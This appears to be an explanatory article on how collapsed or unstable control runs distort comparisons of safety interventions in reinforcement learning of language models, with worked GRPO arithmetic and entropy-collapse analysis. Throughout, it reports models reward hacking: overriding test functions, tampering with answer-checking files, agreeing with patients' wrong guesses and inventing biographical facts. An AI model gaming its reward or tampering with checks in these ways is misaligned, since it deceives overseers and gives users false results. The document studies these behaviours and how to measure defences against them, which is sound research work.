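# Unstable baselines that inflate the apparent benefit of safety interventions

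## Reinforcement learning of language models and the runs a safety method is compared with

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write responses, scoring each one with a number called the reward, and updating the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A safety intervention is a change to this training meant to reduce an unwanted behaviour, for example by penalising responses that a monitor flags as cheating. To measure how an intervention affects a model's abilities, researchers usually train the same model twice, once with the intervention and once without, and compare the results.

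Suppose the model trained with the intervention solves 25% of a set of programming problems and the model trained without it solves 15%. The intervention may have helped the model learn. Or the control run, which didn't use the intervention, may have broken down halfway and finished well below where a healthy run would have ended, in which case the breakdown explains the ten-point gap. The two final scores alone don't show which happened.

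### One step of training

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats a finished response as a sequence of token choices and the model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses that training shifts.

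Developers often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), when a program can check the answers. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a second model.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on LeetCode programming problems. A response earns a reward of 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes the tests. The environment has a deliberate flaw that lets a response define its own version of the function that runs the tests, and so pass without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward by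 exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task.

GRPO first samples a group of responses to one prompt. Say there are four: a correct solution, a hack, and two wrong answers that compile. Their rewards are 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

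Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. The mean reward is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the correct solution and the hack each get an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers get −1. The update will therefore reinforce the hack as strongly as the correct solution.

When a monitor is added as a safety intervention, it penalizes the hack if it catches it. The standard penalty in this study is 3.0, equal to the reward for correctness, so the hack's reward falls to 0.5. The mean falls to 1.25 and the standard deviation to about 1.30.

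| Response | Reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | +1.00 | 3.5 | +1.73 |
| Hack | 3.5 | +1.00 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.58 |

The penalty changed the advantages of all four responses, including the three it was not applied to. The correct solution earned 3.5 with and without the penalty, but its advantage rose from 1.00 to 1.73 because it became the only response above the mean. An intervention of this kind therefore changes how strongly the model learns the task itself. A safety penalty could produce a real gain in capability, so researchers can't attribute a surprising result to a broken control without checking.

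The last part of the step changes the model's weights. For each token, GRPO computes a ratio $\rho$: the probability the updated policy gives the token, divided by the probability the policy gave it when it wrote the response. The update then tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, there is nothing to gain from making a token in a good response more than 1.2 times as probable as it was at sampling, or from pushing a token in a bad response below 0.8 times. This keeps one batch of responses from moving the policy very far. The choice of $\varepsilon$ is a compromise, and DeepSeek's later report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both sides of it: a low value cuts off the learning signal from many tokens and hurts performance, while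 a high value may make training unstable. (DeepSeek settled on 10 for one stage of that model's training, which is hardly a clip at all.)

Dividing by the standard deviation looks like housekeeping, but it has consequences. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work them out for rewards of 1 (right) and 0 (wrong). If $k$ of $G$ responses are right, the standard deviation is

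$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and they prove that the size of a prompt's update is proportional to this same number. An evenly split group teaches the most. A group in which all responses are right, or all wrong, teaches nothing, since every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Software adds a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, so that it never divides by zero.) Such groups are common. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put them at 44% for groups of eight.

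Two popular variants treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, and DAPO discards the unanimous groups. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division favours prompts whose answers vary little, but that removing it gives less weight to hard prompts with only a few correct answers, which may be worth learning from. An intervention run and its control should at least use the same variant, or the comparison mixes the effect of the intervention with that of the update rule.

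### Two meanings of "baseline"

The group mean in the advantage formula is also called a baseline. *DeepSeekMath* uses the word this way, for the average reward of the sampled responses, and the term is much older than language models. Bay and Yearick explain that subtracting a number that does not depend on the response being scored reduces the variance of the update without changing its average direction. The group mean does depend slightly on that response, since the response is in the group, but subtracting it gives the same result as subtracting the average reward of the *other* responses and then multiplying the difference by a constant, which is three quarters in a group of four.

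In an experiment, a baseline is something to compare with, usually another training run. An unstable baseline in this sense is a control run that collapsed, diverged or never trained properly. This meaning has little to do with the baseline subtracted from rewards in reinforcement learning, although a methods section can use both in one sentence. A run that subtracts its group means correctly can still fail as a control.

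### Settings that shape a run

Entropy measures how random the policy is. It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many next tokens and zero when one token has all of it. For two equally likely tokens, entropy is 0.69 (in the natural-logarithm units most software reports), and for two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, it is 0.06. Training tends to lower entropy because it favors responses that have already earned high rewards. If entropy falls so far that all responses in a group are nearly the same, their rewards also match, and the advantages fall to zero.

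A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the two models' probabilities differ, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* and Wong and colleagues used 0.001. Srivastava and Aggarwal credit the penalty with keeping a policy from producing gibberish that happens to exploit the reward. The penalty can therefore both stabilize a run and restrain reward hacking, so a study that uses it only in the intervention run mixes these two effects in its comparison.

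The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. Too low a rate leaves a model undertrained, and too high a rate can ruin it. *DeepSeekMath* used a rate of one millionth, *DeepSeek-R1* used three millionths, and Wong and colleagues used seventy millionths. The last figure is not directly comparable with the other two because Wong and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA). They searched for good settings on the programming task, then kept them fixed for every environment and every intervention. This was fair in one important respect, since no intervention received tuning that its control did not.

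A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In this study it mainly determined the order of the training problems. The researchers repeated every experiment with ten seeds. On an easier set of programming problems, the model learned to hack in 60% of the runs without a monitor, though only the seed differed between them. A researcher who ran each condition only once would have had a 40% chance of seeing no hacking, and might have credited the next intervention with preventing it.

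### Three comparison points

Wong and colleagues compare each intervention run with three other models: the model before training, a clean control trained in the environment with its flaw removed, and an unmitigated control trained in the flawed environment with no intervention.

Comparing a trained model with the model before training shows whether the run taught anything. This only works if there is room to improve, so the researchers ask that a good test environment start with performance well below its ceiling. The same comparison is also the quickest check on a control. Wong and colleagues call a run degenerated when its share of correct answers falls below half the starting rate. A control that ends below its own starting point has lost ability, through either hacking or a training failure, and a safety method can easily outperform it.

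The unmitigated control shows that the flaw leads to hacking under these settings, and how much. Without it, a low hacking rate in the intervention run might only mean that the model would never have found the hack anyway.

The clean control estimates what the model would have learned from training without the flaw. In the programming environment, the researchers close the loophole. In a second environment, the model answers patients' medical questions, and the flaw is a leading question at the end of each prompt, combined with partial credit for agreeing with the patient's wrong guess. The clean version omits the leading questions. The final test of medical performance omits them too, so the clean control trains on prompts of the same form as the test, while the intervention run does not. This probably makes the clean control a little too hard for the intervention run to match, which is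 a safer error than making it too easy.

### What "preserves capability" claims

An intervention preserves capability if the model ends up about as capable as it would have been without a flaw to exploit, so the relevant measure is the gap between the intervention run and the clean control. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which covers the programming and medical environments, reports that the best interventions performed comparably to models trained in the environment without the flaw. Low hacking does not by itself show that capability was preserved. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), another test environment for reward hacking, every intervention brought hacking below 20%, but only penalties and a filter on the earlier training data preserved performance on the real task.

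Beating the unmitigated control is a weaker result, because that run spent its training learning to cheat. Almost anything that stops the cheating may beat it. A third environment from Wong and colleagues shows how much the choice of opponent matters. There the model writes short biographies, and the flawed reward counts detail double, which leads the model to invent facts. The share of factual claims that checked out was 0.23 before training, 0.49 in the clean control and 0.11 in the unmitigated control. The best intervention that used a language model as monitor reached 0.32. Against the unmitigated control, that is nearly three times the accuracy. Against the clean control, it is a loss of about a third. (This intervention run also trained on somewhat easier subjects, so even the second comparison is not exact.)

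The unmitigated control can also score higher than the same intervention. The biography task's overall score adds up detail, correctness and quality, with an adjustment for overly simple prose. The control reached 1.46 and the intervention only 1.25, because invented details raised the score. A capability score that rewards the hack can therefore make a good intervention appear to reduce capability.

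The clean control should be the main comparison, but it can fail like any other training run. Of the 670 runs in the study, 12 degenerated. Ten of these involved a monitor, so in this study interventions broke down more often than controls. The other two used a reward that gave credit for each test passed, and one of them was in the clean environment. Its responses abruptly grew until all of them hit the length limit. If that run had been the only clean control, an intervention would have appeared to improve the model even if the model had learned nothing.

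## How a failed control run distorts the comparison

Failed control runs can inflate the apparent benefit of an intervention. The amount of inflation depends on how many points a run loses when it fails and how much more often control runs fail than intervention runs.

### The size of the bias

Suppose a healthy control run scores $\mu$ and a failed run scores $\varphi$. The intervention changes the score of a healthy run by $d$, which is its true effect and may be negative. A fraction $p_c$ of the control runs fails, and a fraction $p_t$ of the intervention runs. If failed runs score about the same in both groups, the averages are

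$$\text{control} = (1-p_c)\,\mu + p_c\,\varphi$$

$$\text{intervention} = (1-p_t)(\mu+d) + p_t\,\varphi$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $(1-p_t)\,d + (p_c-p_t)(\mu-\varphi)$. When $d$ is small, the apparent effect is therefore about

$$d + (p_c-p_t)(\mu-\varphi)$$

The second term is the bias, and it can easily be larger than $d$. In an invented example, healthy controls score 30, a failed control scores 5, and every intervention run scores 28, so the intervention really lowers the score by 2 points. If one of three controls fails, the control average drops to 21.7, and the intervention appears to raise the score by 6.3 points. "Capability retained" then comes out at 129%, when the true figure is 93%.

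Far fewer failures would still hide the intervention's 2-point loss. Each failure lowers a control run's score by 25 points, so the loss disappears from the comparison of averages once 8% of control runs fail, or about one in twelve. Reporting the median would have avoided the problem in this example, because the median of 30, 30 and 5 is 30. If two of the three runs had failed, the median would have been 5.

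### How often chance is enough

Suppose every run fails with probability 10%, with or without the intervention, and a study trains three runs of each kind. At least one control run fails in 27% of such studies ($1-0.9^3$). In about 20%, a control run fails and no intervention run does, so chance makes the intervention look better than it is. The reverse is equally likely, and over many studies the two errors would cancel. They may not cancel in published results, because a researcher whose new method collapses will probably look for a bug and run it again, but has less reason to do so when the control collapses.

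Actual failure rates vary widely. In Wong and colleagues' study, under 2% of runs degenerated. At that rate, at least one of three controls would fail about 5% of the time. In *FlowEval* (2026), a study of models that control robots, 5 of 17 fine-tuning runs of one model collapsed when the training set held 500 demonstrations, while none of 51 runs of a later version did. At the 5-in-17 rate, about two-thirds of studies with three controls would have at least one failed control.

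Even without a collapse, runs can differ a great deal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, with identical settings but different seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and compared them as if they were different methods. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Three runs are also too few to estimate a training recipe's variability precisely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three seeds, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

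### A published case, and why dropping failed runs does not repair it

In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) trained a small Llama model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested whether ordering the problems from easy to hard helps. The design is the same as in a safety study, although the question isn't about safety.

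The four control runs solved 43.2%, 47.0%, 7.7% and 7.7% of the test problems, an average of 26.4%. A fixed easy-to-hard schedule averaged 35.0%, an apparent gain of 8.6 points. But on the two seeds whose control runs did not collapse, the schedule averaged 43.2% and the control 45.1%. Pant and colleagues report every score, point out the two collapses and warn readers about the average.

An obvious fix is to discard the failed runs, and researchers have often done so. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) counts a run as failed if its final accuracy is no better than that of always guessing the most common answer. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) filters out failures with a similar rule and averages five successful runs. *FlowEval* excludes the whole 500-demonstration condition from its main analysis of the unstable model.

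Medical statisticians call the problem with this repair "truncation by death". Some patients in a trial die before doctors can measure the outcome, and *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) explains that comparing only the survivors does not give a causal effect. A treatment that keeps the frailest patients alive will have more frail patients among its survivors, and may look harmful as a result.

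The same thing happens with the Countdown runs. Dropping the two failed controls raises the control average to 45.1%, but the fixed schedule's average still includes its weak scores on those seeds, 19.2% and 34.3%, so its gain of 8.6 points over the control becomes a loss of 10.1 points. The table also shows the adaptive schedule that Pant and colleagues propose, which adjusts the difficulty to the model's progress.

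| Difference from the control, in points | All runs | Failed controls dropped | Two seeds with a healthy control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | +8.6 | −10.1 | −1.9 |
| Adaptive schedule | +16.0 | −2.7 | +7.3 |

The average over all runs is the score to expect from training once without checking whether the run failed. But it mixes the intervention's effect on whether a run fails with its effect on the score of runs that don't. To isolate the second kind of effect in medical trials, statisticians try to compare only patients who would have survived under either treatment. The last column of the table is a rough version of this comparison, and it suggests that the adaptive schedule helps healthy runs while the fixed one does not.

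Two seeds are very little evidence, though, and selecting seeds on which the control did well favours the control. A shared seed also doesn't make two runs alike. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran one algorithm twice with the same hundred seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because graphics processors add their own randomness. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), which trains models to predict an environment, reports that one seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another.

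### Three causes of a low control score

A control run may fail because of the same harm that the intervention prevents. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the files that check its answer. One model that had seen a few hacks in earlier training hacked in 96% of its test responses, and models that learned to hack got worse at the real puzzle or stopped improving. When the researchers penalised hacks, real performance recovered and kept rising. The control scored low here because the model could tamper with the checks, so the intervention's gain over it is a real benefit. A control without such a flaw can't fail this way, so a low score there must have another cause.

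The control may instead have failed because its settings were fragile and the intervention happened to steady them. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to operate web pages. The model succeeded on 49.1% of tasks before training. After training, it succeeded on 52.7% at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, 33.3% at 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 0% at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Gan and colleagues rule out reward hacking as the cause. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start and lowering it afterwards prevented the collapse, but did not credibly improve on the model's success rate before training.

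If someone had added a safety penalty at the highest learning rate and the model had kept its 49%, the penalty would have appeared to preserve the model's abilities. The effect would be real under those settings, but an ordinary learning-rate schedule might achieve the same. Researchers can test this by adding the same schedule to both the control and the intervention runs.

Running more seeds doesn't reveal this kind of failure. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied training in which an older copy of the model writes the responses. When the copy was up to 32 updates old, training with a learning rate of one ten-millionth collapsed after 320 updates with all three seeds. With a rate a fifth lower, training survived for about 1,400 updates. A safety intervention that reduced the size of the updates by a similar amount could conceivably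 prevent a collapse, although Song and colleagues tested no safety methods.

Finally, the control may have failed by chance, in which case the intervention has done nothing. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two runs of a GRPO variant with identical settings. One stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about step 78. Luck can also raise a score. One configuration in Gan and colleagues' study seemed to beat the starting model, but it averaged 49.7% across six training seeds, and the researchers attributed the earlier result to a lucky seed.

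In the formula, fragile settings make $p_c$ higher than $p_t$, while under chance the two probabilities are equal and only the observed failures differ. Damage from the harm itself doesn't bias a comparison with an unmitigated control, because preventing that damage is part of the intervention's purpose. The causes can combine, since fragile settings make chance failures common.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested its anti-hacking interventions in a clean environment, where no hack was available, and coding ability differed between methods by no more than sampling error. This result counts against the idea that the interventions improve training in general. It counts less against the idea that they stabilize training, because a stabilizing effect would not show up if no run was close to collapse.

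### Is stability not a benefit in itself?

Pant and colleagues present the two collapsed controls as evidence that the adaptive schedule makes training more robust, and this argument has some merit. A method that really makes failure rarer saves time and money, and a developer who can afford only one run has good reason to want it.

But that is a claim about failure rates, and three or four runs are hardly enough to support it. It is also a different claim from "preserves capability". When a model collapses, developers usually notice and train again or go back to an earlier copy rather than release it. In the invented example, if one control in three really fails, a developer who reruns failures needs 1.5 runs on average to get a model that scores 30. The intervention saves half a run but produces a model that scores 28. Some developers would accept that trade, but a reader who sees only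 the figure of 129% wouldn't know there was one. A developer whose training was already stable would just lose the 2 points.

Stability matters more when a failure is hard to notice. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, loss on held-out data, the usual warning sign, kept improving while the models collapsed. A developer who relied on that loss would have kept the broken model.

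### The last checkpoint or the best one

Training software periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and researchers choose which one to score. If the model's performance declines late in a run, this choice can matter more than the intervention. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) follows a model through nearly a hundred short bouts of training on programming problems. In 36% of the bouts with an older algorithm and 38% of those with GRPO, the pass rate ended more than 0.2 below its peak.

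Scoring the last checkpoint counts the control's whole decline against it and makes the result depend on when training stops. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), plain GRPO collapsed around step 200. A weak version of the proposed stabilizer delayed the collapse until about step 220, and a strong version prevented it. Researchers who stopped at step 210 would have thought the weak version prevented it too. Song and colleagues warn of the same mistake with learning rates, since a lower rate may only postpone the failure.

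Scoring a run by its best checkpoint removes the effect of the collapse, but the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will overstate true performance by about 3 points on average. This distorts a comparison most when only one side is scored this way. Agarwal and colleagues found that such a difference in scoring explained the reported lead of CURL, a game-playing algorithm, over an earlier one called DER. CURL's published score was the maximum of ten evaluations during training. When they scored DER the same way, it came out far ahead of CURL.

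Tuning creates the same bias. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that an algorithm with more settings to choose from can win just because its score is the best of more attempts. A safety method tuned for weeks has this advantage over a control with default settings.

A control run that collapses early can also end up with less training than the method it is compared with. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the last valid score of its GRPO control before the run collapsed at about step 160. That score excludes the collapse, but the proposed method trained beyond step 400. Some of its lead may come from the extra training, and the two scores alone can't separate that from the method's effect on a healthy run.

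*Credit Where It Matters* (2026) uses a sounder procedure: it picks the checkpoint with the highest validation score for every method, measures the final result on separate benchmarks, and examines the full training curves for stability. The separate benchmarks matter because choosing and scoring a checkpoint on the same questions can inflate its result, as *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes. Publishing the curves also matters because an averaged score can hide instability. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) averages ten consecutive checkpoints, but moves this window back whenever its last score falls more than 2% below the mean of the previous nine. This rule is meant to reduce noise, but it could also exclude a late collapse from the average.

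In a safety study, the chosen checkpoint needs a safety score as well as a capability score. If real performance falls as hacking rises, the unmitigated control's best checkpoint is probably an early one that hardly hacks. An intervention may show little advantage over it on either measure, in which case stopping early might have worked almost as well. (This assumes that the researchers can measure real performance. A developer who doesn't know about the flaw may not be able to.)

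### When the intervention run fails

The bias changes sign when the intervention runs fail more often than the controls. In the invented example, suppose all three controls score 30, two intervention runs score 28, and the third collapses to 5. The intervention average is then 20.3, and a true loss of 2 points looks like a loss of 9.7. This error can affect safety research, since most of the degenerated runs in Wong and colleagues' study used a monitor.

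Sumit, Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, give an example from outside safety. They trained a small model to choose the right software function for a request, and tested whether also training it to imitate a larger model improved accuracy. Without the imitation objective, accuracy averaged 82.6%. With it, five seeds gave 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%, an average of 61.1%. The imitation objective seems to lower accuracy by more than 21 points, but the two best seeds averaged only about one point below the model trained without it. On the seed that reached 82.0%, the model without the imitation objective got only 75.7%, so anyone who ran that seed alone would have reported a gain.

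Sumit and colleagues also tried introducing the imitation objective gradually, from the fifth of ten passes through the data. None of the four seeds collapsed, and accuracy averaged 82.5%. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy seems to have come from applying the objective at full strength from the start. The same could happen with a safety penalty, and a researcher who tested only the abrupt version would wrongly conclude that the penalty itself greatly reduced accuracy.

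A stable training method can also exaggerate how much safety training harms a model's abilities, if it changes more of the model than it needs to. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that teaching reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning, and concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the experiment on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training all the weights did reduce reasoning accuracy. Training a small set of added weights on the same refusals made the models about as safe, with reasoning close to the original level. Most of the loss in these models therefore came from training all the weights. In models tuned to follow instructions, however, training only the added weights failed to preserve the original ability.

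## Entropy collapse in the control run

Entropy collapse is a common reason for a control run to underperform, because GRPO stops learning once the responses in a group all receive the same reward. An intervention run that keeps higher entropy, even for reasons unrelated to safety, may continue learning and end with better results than the control.

### Why training lowers entropy

Suppose a policy has only two possible answers to a problem. It gives the correct one with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2, so its entropy is 0.50 nats. If the correct answer earns 1 and the wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.8. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.2 for the correct answer and −0.8 for the wrong one.

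Training acts on the logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. Plain policy-gradient training changes each answer's logit by the product of its probability, its advantage and the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1 (far too large in practice, but convenient here), the correct answer's logit changes by 0.8 × 0.2 = +0.16 and the wrong answer's by 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16. The probability of the correct answer rises from 0.80 to 0.85 and the entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.43, so the policy becomes both better and more predictable in the same step.

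If the rare answer had been correct, the two changes would have swapped signs and entropy would have risen to 0.57. Further training on the same problem would raise it until the two answers were equally likely, and then lower it.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the general rule. For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately

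$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta z(a)\big)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$ and $\Delta z(a)$ is the change in its logit. The covariance is positive when likely tokens gain more than unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. In the example above it is 0.071, which matches the drop from 0.50 to 0.43. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy problems. This is what one would expect of a model that already knows something about the subject, since its likelier answers are right more often.

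Later tests of the rule disagree, apparently because they test different versions of it. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes with six objectives, one run each, and measured how the logits actually changed between saved checkpoints. The rule correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell in 42 of 44 intervals, and its median error was 12.7%.

The rule did much worse when other researchers estimated the logit changes from advantages, as Cui and colleagues do in practice. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found a correlation of at most 0.05 between the estimated and actual changes in entropy. They blame an assumption that entropy is the same for all prompts in a batch. Their own formula, which also accounts for clipping and for the entropy at each position in the text, reached a correlation of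 about 0.4. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, also found weak correlations and suspect the optimizer. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which rescales the update of every weight. The covariance rule is therefore better at explaining a fall in entropy afterwards than at predicting one from the rewards.

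### Entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve relating entropy to test performance. They trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They used no KL penalty and nothing else to hold entropy up. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while performance rose quickly and then levelled off. Of 2,400 updates, the first 200 accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement. The curve is

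$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is performance, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches $b-a$, which they interpret as a ceiling. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the final score with a typical error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

If this relation holds for a control run, the run will gain almost nothing from more training once its entropy is used up. Its score levels off rather than falling, so the curve may look healthy.

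The curve describes only runs in which nobody controls the entropy. Cui and colleagues say that it may not be universal, and they saw no relation between the level of entropy and performance when they controlled entropy. Jin and colleagues held a model's entropy near its starting value throughout training, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose, eventually above that of a model whose entropy had collapsed.

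The relation between entropy and performance also depends on the model and the task. Jin and colleagues found that, in a Qwen model, higher entropy correlated with better instruction-following (a rank correlation of 0.63) but worse programming (−0.89). In a Llama model, higher entropy correlated with worse instruction-following (−0.83).

### Groups that agree

Unanimous groups become more common as entropy falls. In the two-answer example, these are groups in which all 16 responses give the same answer. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of the rewards in a group of $g$ responses as $p(1-p)(g-1)/g$ when a fraction $p$ of responses is correct.

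| Probability of the likelier answer | Entropy (nats) | Unanimous groups of 16 | Expected reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | under 0.01% | 0.234 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 3% | 0.150 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 44% | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 85% | 0.009 |

When the policy gives its likelier answer with probability 0.99, 85% of groups contain only that answer and provide no training signal. If the answer is correct, this hardly matters, because the policy has little left to learn from that problem. If it is wrong, the policy is stuck at a 1% success rate, and only 15% of groups contain a correct answer to learn from. Entropy is 0.056 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

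Real responses are longer than this and can differ in wording while earning the same reward. All the responses in a group can therefore earn the same reward even when entropy is fairly high, for example when the problem is too hard for the model.

Discarding unanimous groups, as DAPO does, saves computation but doesn't prevent the collapse. Cui and colleagues discarded them too, and entropy still fell to near zero.

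A stalled run can also get worse. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* describes a cycle in which low entropy leads to matching rewards and the learning signal disappears. The optimizer's leftover momentum and its weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, then keep changing the model and erode its ability. How severely entropy collapsed in these experiments depended on how long the model had trained on worked examples before reinforcement learning, so an intervention run and its control should start from the same checkpoint.

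### Which updates cause the collapse

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses to each. To find out which updates lower entropy, they trained one model only on tokens with advantages of zero or above, and another only on tokens with advantages of zero or below. Tokens with zero advantage have no effect, so the first model learned only from better-than-average responses and the second only from worse-than-average ones. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the first model and 0.884 in the second. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with final entropies of 0.028 and 2.18. Hao and colleagues also found that training only on successes quickly collapsed entropy, while training only on failures kept it high.

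A model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability. Rewarding these tokens makes them even more likely, which lowers entropy, while penalising them moves probability to the alternatives, which raises it. Hao and colleagues, who classify updates by token probability and advantage, describe the opposite effects for rare tokens, where a reward raises entropy and a penalty lowers it. Entropy collapses when the updates that lower it outweigh those that raise it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, found that the entropy-lowering updates consistently outweigh the others, and propose rescaling the two kinds of update to balance them.

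In Jin and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of updates per batch of responses from one to four lowered the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. Reducing the training data to about 600 problems lowered it from 0.118 to between 0.02 and 0.03.

### Remedies and their effect on scores

Asymmetric clipping sets different limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability. With the usual ε of 0.2, if a token in a good response has a probability of 1%, the objective stops rewarding increases above 1.2%. A token at 90% can't rise by a fifth, so the upper limit never restrains it. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens while common ones can still grow. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2. In Jin and colleagues' study, training with the higher upper limit ended with an entropy of 0.539, compared with 0.018 for ordinary GRPO. Loosening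 the lower limit instead allowed rare tokens in bad responses to lose probability faster, and entropy fell slightly further, to 0.016.

An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the quantity that training maximizes. Cui and colleagues found the coefficient hard to set. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the other settings. Jin and colleagues had better results with an adaptive bonus, which switches on only when entropy falls below a target.

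Other remedies change how much particular tokens count. Jin and colleagues reduce the weight of tokens with positive advantages whenever entropy is below a target and increase it when entropy is above. Clip-Cov, one of two methods from Cui and colleagues, ignores a few of the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Ignoring about one token in 5,000 was enough to change the whole course of entropy. The contributions were very uneven at the first training step, when the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

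The table shows Jin and colleagues' results on five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy is the share of all responses that were correct, and the last column gives the share of problems with at least one correct response out of 64.

| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
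| Advantages of zero or above only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Advantages of zero or below only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| Asymmetric clipping | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Reweighted positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

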